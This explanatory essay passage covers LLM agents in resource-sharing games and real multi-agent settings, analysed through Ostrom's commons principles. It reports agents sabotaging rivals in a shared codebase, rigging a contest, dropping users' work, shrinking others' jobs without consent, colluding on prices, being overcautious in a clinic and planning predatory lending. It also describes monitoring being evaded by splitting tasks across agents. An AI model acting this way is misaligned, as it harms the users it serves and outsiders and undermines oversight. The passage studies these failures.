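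The gain was also uneven. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, which accounts for almost half of the overall gain. Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one. GPT-5.4 Mini had succeeded in every run without laws, so it could not improve.

Nearly half of the proposals were catch limits. These are particularly effective here because the game takes back any catch above the limit, unless the agents choose a milder penalty. Rehm's agents only had to agree on a rule, because the program handled commitment and monitoring, whereas farmers on a canal have to check on one another and collect fines.

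### Why laws did not save the poor lake

The treasury produced the most intact communities. Ten of its eleven successes kept all five members, and the agents hardly ever proposed to expel anyone. This was mostly because the treasury was large enough to make up for the poor lake. Once the lake has shrunk, the five agents are short by 35 − 28 = 7 tons a round. A treasury of 100 tons covers that for 14 rounds, and the game has only 12. But the agents had to pass a law to share out the treasury. Qwen 3.5 Flash did this well enough to succeed in all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each, and the other five models in none.

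Agents that reasoned for longer had just as many successes as those that didn't, but used harsher methods. They passed 62 per cent of the laws they proposed, compared with 24 per cent otherwise, and all eleven of their successes involved expelling members. They expelled too many, since the lake could have fed four and the groups averaged about two members in the 15 runs with anyone left at the end. Rehm notes that other studies have found stronger reasoners less cooperative, so more thinking is not a dependable remedy.

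Giving one agent the power to make laws produced six successes, and the difference from majority rule could be due to chance. These lawmakers passed slightly fewer laws than the majorities did, even though they never had to win a vote.

Rehm blames the failure on voting, arguing that the agents could see what would save the group and voted it down. Across the three lakes, the agents made 2,171 proposals, about a fifth of which could expel somebody. When the preview named who would be expelled, these proposals passed only 1.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for catch limits.

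On the poor lake, voters may have been right to reject most of the proposals that named victims. Of these 118 proposals, 91 would have expelled two or more members at once, although a healthy lake required expelling only one. Only one of the 91 passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it, and it expelled four of the five agents, including its author. Three of the four expelled agents voted for it. Voters saw the summary and the names, but not the code. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program ranked the agents by how long they had been in the game.

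### What the ballot shows

Some laws expel an agent only if a condition is met, such as the stock falling below a certain level. If the condition is not yet met, the preview names nobody. Such laws passed more often, so Rehm took one from a finished game and put altered versions to a vote almost 2,400 times.

| What the voters saw | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Expulsion now, with the victim's name | 8% |
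| Expulsion later, with no name | 55% |
| Expulsion later, with a note that names the future victim | 33% |

The voters understood what they were voting for. In about two thirds of the cases with a later, unnamed expulsion, they mentioned the expulsion in their explanations. Seeing the full code instead of a summary made them more cautious about every version, but the version with the later expulsion remained far more popular.

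Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more to these agents than their ethical beliefs. But part of the difference may be reasonable, because a threat for bad times may never have to be carried out. Rehm counted 66 conditional laws that passed, and only 24 of the groups that passed them later expelled anyone. Human groups also find it easier to agree on a general rule than on which member should suffer. Under Törbel's hay rule, nobody has to vote on a particular neighbour's cow. Still, the note naming the future victim reduced support by more than a third, even though it didn't change the law. Whoever designs the ballot in such a system therefore has a good deal of influence over the laws.

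A separate set of 5,760 votes tested how firmly the agents hold their views. Each vote was on a law to expel one named agent, who was sometimes the voter. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time. This rose to 91 per cent with an added note about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5 per cent with a note telling them to look after themselves.

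Another note, that an expelled agent would not survive, lowered support for expelling someone else by 10 percentage points. A note requiring a proven offence and a prior warning lowered it by 28 points. The second drop may reflect respect for fair procedure, but the proposed law plainly broke the stated requirement, so a model that was only following instructions would also vote no.

### How far to trust the games

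Separate teams found that agents do better when they can agree on a common limit. GovSim's agents did this by talking, and those in *The Role of Social Learning* did it by voting. Rehm's results with laws on the ample lake also suggest that a common limit helps. The teams also found that most groups failed when the resource was scarce. The games use different rules and models, so neither pattern is likely to come from a quirk of one program.

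The size of any effect depends heavily on the prompt. Models that had failed every time succeeded when the scenario changed from fish to rubbish, and one sentence in the prompt moved Rehm's voters from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Fishers want fish whether or not anyone is studying them, but an agent's goals in these games come largely from its instructions. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model interprets a role than of what it would do with interests of its own.

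The models may also have encountered these games in training. Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's fisheries appear in many textbooks, and newer models' training data may include descriptions of GovSim itself. *The Role of Social Learning* raises this objection to games with openly stated payoffs, where a model could recall the right answer instead of working it out. This makes GPT-4-turbo's perfect score in the reproduction hard to interpret. The energy reserve and Rehm's shrinking lakes are less open to the objection, and models did much worse on them. Repeating GovSim with a stock of 137 tons that grows by 60 per cent would be an easy way to check for recall.

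Most of the studies use the same model for every agent. Five copies with nearly the same prompt tend to choose nearly the same catch, so they can all hold back without having to trust one another. Two farmers who were certain to act alike would find even the prisoner's dilemma easy, because they would only have to compare both working with both staying at home. This advantage can disappear quickly, as the mixed groups of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini show.

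Runs of twelve rounds are too short to show whether an institution lasts, and agents that know which round is the last have a reason to take as much as they can. Two of Borah's best-behaved kings, played by GPT-4o and o3, took little until the final round and then took a large share. Many of the figures for single models come from only three or five runs. Several teams also used smaller models, such as Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to save money, so those models' failures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

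Agents in these games do little of the enforcement themselves. GovSim publishes every catch without requiring anything from the agents, and Rehm's program automatically takes back the excess. Second-order free riding, in which agents leave enforcement to others, therefore hardly arises. To test it, researchers would have to let agents decide whether to give up some of their own catch in exchange for inspections.

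## What carries over to AI agents at work in the world?

AI agents at work already share computing budgets, codebases and the attention of the people who check their output. In tests that imitate this work, agents that each serve a different person waste much of what they share, more often through poor coordination than through greed. Most of Ostrom's principles could help them, as long as rights and penalties apply to the people behind the agents.

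### What working agents share

PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* describes an agent that manages its owner's email and meetings all night and by morning has used more computing than most subscribers use in a month, for a flat fee of $20. Because the fee doesn't rise with use, the owner has little reason to limit the agent. Anthropic tightened its usage rules, and third-party agents lost access.

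Agents also share less obvious resources. Programmers' agents queue to add changes to the same codebase, and several people's agents can add dishes to one group order at the delivery company DoorDash. Human attention is limited too, since an hour spent checking one change can't be spent on another. *マルチエージェントは「チーム」になれるのか* (及川, 2026), a column for Japanese software developers, cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI on 1,255 teams. Teams with heavy AI use merged 98 per cent more code changes, but review time rose by 91 per cent.

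### One agent each, or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compared a single agent that serves every user with a team in which each user has their own. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, their jobs need 288 million units of model output and the budget allows 100 million.
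- Four programmers each want a repair merged before a release deadline, but the machines that test changes cannot get through them all in time.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find that patient another.
- A group orders food or books a trip together, and one member makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

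The table shows how close the groups came to the best possible result, first with Claude Opus 5 and then with Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in a team could message one another.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for code changes | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

In the group orders, the single agent honoured the member's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams that could not send messages rarely honoured it. With the computing budget, those teams achieved only 7 and 2 per cent of the best result.

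The problems and remedies differed between settings. When agents shared a computing budget, many in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When the researchers told this leader to put the most valuable jobs first, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent.

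The programmers' agents mostly needed to know which repairs mattered most. Teams reached 97 per cent when everyone knew the release manager's priorities and a leader began by dropping the least important repair. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a leader.

In the clinic, agents were too cautious, offering urgent patients a waiting list or a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call raised success to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's rate.

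The group orders failed largely because of timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but often had not read it yet. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without that block. Letting only a leader place the order made hardly any difference.

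Most of these failures don't resemble Hardin's pasture, where each herdsman knowingly takes too much, but some agents did put their own users first. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually had higher total scores, so a high total can hide harm to individual users.

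The comparison also favours the single agent because it sees every request at once. Competing companies would rarely agree to give one agent all that information. A single agent can also do worse as the number of users grows. *Org-Agent* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, an ordinary agent's score for scheduling meetings fell by 4.58 points with each additional user, while the score of an agent built for organisations fell by 1.67.

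Even agents with no conflict of interest can struggle to coordinate. On CooperBench, a set of 652 programming tasks, pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Those models date from 2025, but *Worse Together* shows that teams of newer models can still have trouble coordinating.

### Three agents, one codebase

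Some conflicts come from the users' instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Only one language could win, so the copies were in much the same position as three fishing crews that want the same site.

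The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's processes, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of those runs one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

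In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. The agent working in Rust, a programming language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned the work their users had asked for. The contest settled a dispute, as the lottery for fishing sites did at Alanya. But Alanya's fishers were bargaining over their own catch, while the losing agents made a concession for users who had not agreed to it.

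Another of Anthropic's experiments is closer to Hardin's pasture. Agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. To get their own jobs through, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic attributes such failures partly to the agents being alike. Agents that run the same model often make the same choice at the same time. In another test, 18 of 30 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Copies of one model can therefore all draw on a shared resource at once, just as they all held back in some of the fishing games.

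### When some of the players are machines

People and AI agents will often draw on the same resource, and a government might require the agents to cooperate, hoping that people will follow. Hintze and Adami tested this idea in a model in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024).

Each group has five members, who may each put 1 into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of r, and all five share it equally. A contributor gets back only r/5 of their own contribution, so a selfish player contributes only if r is at least 5, although the group gains whenever r is above 1. The model has 1,024 simulated people, and AI agents replace some of their neighbours. Over 10,000 generations, those who earn more leave more successors.

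- **The agents must always contribute.** The simulated people contribute no more than before. The agents' money benefits free riders as much as contributors, so it doesn't change which choice pays better.
- **People control the agents.** They set the agents to contribute and keep their own money. The agents bear the cost, and their controllers share the benefit.
- **The agents copy the person they are playing with.** People now begin to contribute at much lower values of r.

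The third result follows from simple arithmetic. If a fraction ρ of your four neighbours are agents that copy you, your contribution of 1 brings in another 4ρ from them. You get back r(1 + 4ρ)/5, so you at least break even when r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ). This threshold is 5 with no copying agents, about 1.7 with two, and 1 with four, at which point the dilemma disappears.

This depends on who pays for the agents. In the model, the person they copy pays nothing for their contributions. If you had to pay for two copying agents yourself, you would put in 3 to get back 3r/5, and the threshold would return to 5. The agents also copy perfectly, and the simulated people respond only to earnings. Real conditional cooperators might contribute more if they saw machines contribute, so the first result does not show that compulsory cooperation would fail to influence people.

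Compulsory restraint can work less well for a shared resource, because selfish users take some of what the agents leave. Suppose four of the eight players in the token game are agents that must put in 4.5 tokens each, and the other four are selfish people with 25 tokens each. Each person's best choice rises from 8 tokens to 10.8. The total put in falls only from 64 tokens to 61.2, and the group's surplus rises from 128 cents to 165. Each person then gets about 29 cents, while each agent's owner gets 12, compared with 16 without the rule, so owners would have a strong reason to evade it.

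### Ostrom's principles when agents have owners

The farmers and fishers in Ostrom's cases could recognise one another and expected to meet again. Software agents may not be able to recognise one another or count on meeting again, which changes how several of her principles apply.

**User boundaries** are hard to draw when the users are agents that can be copied. Suppose a service divides 1,000 calls an hour equally among agents, and ten people run one each. If one person starts ten more, each agent gets 50 calls, so that person gets 550 and everyone else gets 50. The limit therefore has to apply to owners, however many agents they run. An owner could also erase a bad record by replacing the agent with a fresh copy. In the model by Clark and colleagues, that would rule out cooperation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses registering agents and giving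 them credentials that others can verify, which would help if one owner could not register under several names.

**Resource boundaries** are clear for a computing budget, which has an exact size, but it is much harder to say how many code changes a tired reviewer can check properly.

**Fit with local conditions** matters for agents too. In *Worse Together*, a leader rescued the computing budget but didn't help with group orders, which needed a rule about reading messages. A flat fee gives a poor **fit between use and upkeep**, since light users pay as much as people whose agents run all night. Charging by use would correct this.

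**Collective choice** is meant for the people who live under the rules, mainly the users. If agents vote on users' behalf, each owner should have one vote, or the owner with the most agents will win. Agents may also vote badly. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which some members held crucial facts that the others lacked. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

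**Monitoring** should be easier than on a canal, because a platform can log every action. But agents must not be able to alter the logs, since some agents in the codebase experiment planned to pass as rivals or as routine system software. Checking each agent separately is also not enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because somebody had divided harmful tasks among several agents.

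**Graduated sanctions** work on people who have money to lose and a future to protect, but an AI agent may have neither. If an agent stops running when its task is done, and its instructions cover only that task, the threat of later retaliation won't deter it. In the grim trigger calculation, its δ is zero even if its owner plans to use the service for years. Fines and suspensions therefore have to reach the owner, along with an explanation, because the owner may not know what the agent did. Penalties can start low, since the first offence may come from careless instructions. If every breach shows up in the logs, penalties can also stay low, because a fine doesn't have to be large to deter people when it is certain.

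**Conflict resolution** was missing when the three agents fought over the codebase. Some of them eventually asked for a human to intervene, but nobody had told them whom to ask. Naming a person who could settle disputes within minutes might have prevented most of the sabotage.

**Recognition of rights** and **nested enterprises** both depend on who controls the system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Where one organisation governs, a manager can give the agents permission to settle some matters themselves. On the open internet, a population of agents could capture shared infrastructure, and no single organisation would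 have the power to stop it. Agreements among agents there would need support from larger bodies, as the reserves in the Gulf of California did when poachers arrived.

### Who should make the rules?

One view is that agents should build their own institutions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise as they happen. Agents may also have better information than a distant manager about which jobs are waiting and which can be delayed. Ostrom's evidence seems to support this view, since irrigators often did better with their own rules than with an agency's. The truces between Mythos 5 agents suggest that strong models can reach agreements that nobody designed for them.

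The other view is that people should design the rules and keep control of them. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, write that the same agents often succeed or fail depending only on how people manage them. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35 per cent of 23 hard mathematics problems when its agents worked independently, and 78 per cent when they first explored different ideas and then checked promising answers as a team. But those agents had one goal and one manager, so the result applies more to a single company's agents than to rivals that share a resource.

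To divide resources among rivals, Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which every user starts with the same amount of a special currency. Suppose two people have 100 credits each and both need a powerful computer. One pays 70 to use it tonight, and the other pays 20 to use it tomorrow. The result passes what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the envy test if neither would prefer the other's slot and remaining credits. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would be left out. Someone must also run the auction and decide who gets credits, so users would still face the question of who makes the rules.

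The second view is stronger on who should have the final say. Ostrom's farmers had good reason to choose their rules carefully, because bad rules would leave them hungry, but when agents make a bad rule, the people they work for suffer. Those people cannot approve every decision, though, because their attention is one of the scarce resources. A reasonable division follows Ostrom's levels of rules. People would decide who may use the resource, how much may be taken in total, what the penalties are and how these rules can be changed. Within those limits, agents would settle operational matters such as whose job runs next, and they could propose changes to the rules people set. This resembles Alanya, where national law let the cooperatives make local arrangements, except that the fishers were arranging their own affairs.

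People who design rules can still get them wrong, as the development agency did at Tanrwan. The users who live with the results therefore need a way to change the rules, and a platform's owner should not have sole power to set them.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Agents that cooperate well with one another may harm others by doing so. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they sold goods that cost each of them the same. Each seller gains by undercutting the others, but all of them earn less if they all do it, which makes this a social dilemma. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The minimum prices protected the sellers' earnings by making buyers pay more.

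Cooperation may also depend on who made the agent. Hintze and Adami imagine a company that programs its self-driving cars to give way more readily to cars of the same brand. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that agents can learn to favour their own group without anyone telling them to.

Outsiders can suffer even if no agent intends to harm them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, studied teams of agents with different roles. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that in all 12 simulated tasks, teams did better than a single agent on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, while the team planned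 a campaign in low-income areas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, compared with 0.1 and 1.0 for the single agent.

The researchers blame the division of labour. Agents with narrow tasks did not consider the whole plan, and they ignored messages from colleagues that raised ethical concerns. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two older models, so teamwork does not inevitably cause it.

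Ostrom's principles offer outsiders little protection. A cartel can have clear membership, careful monitoring and graduated penalties, and these would make it last longer. People affected by an agreement therefore need an authority outside the group that can inspect and cancel it. Banning private messages is not enough. When Anthropic removed the sellers' direct channels, the sellers used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.
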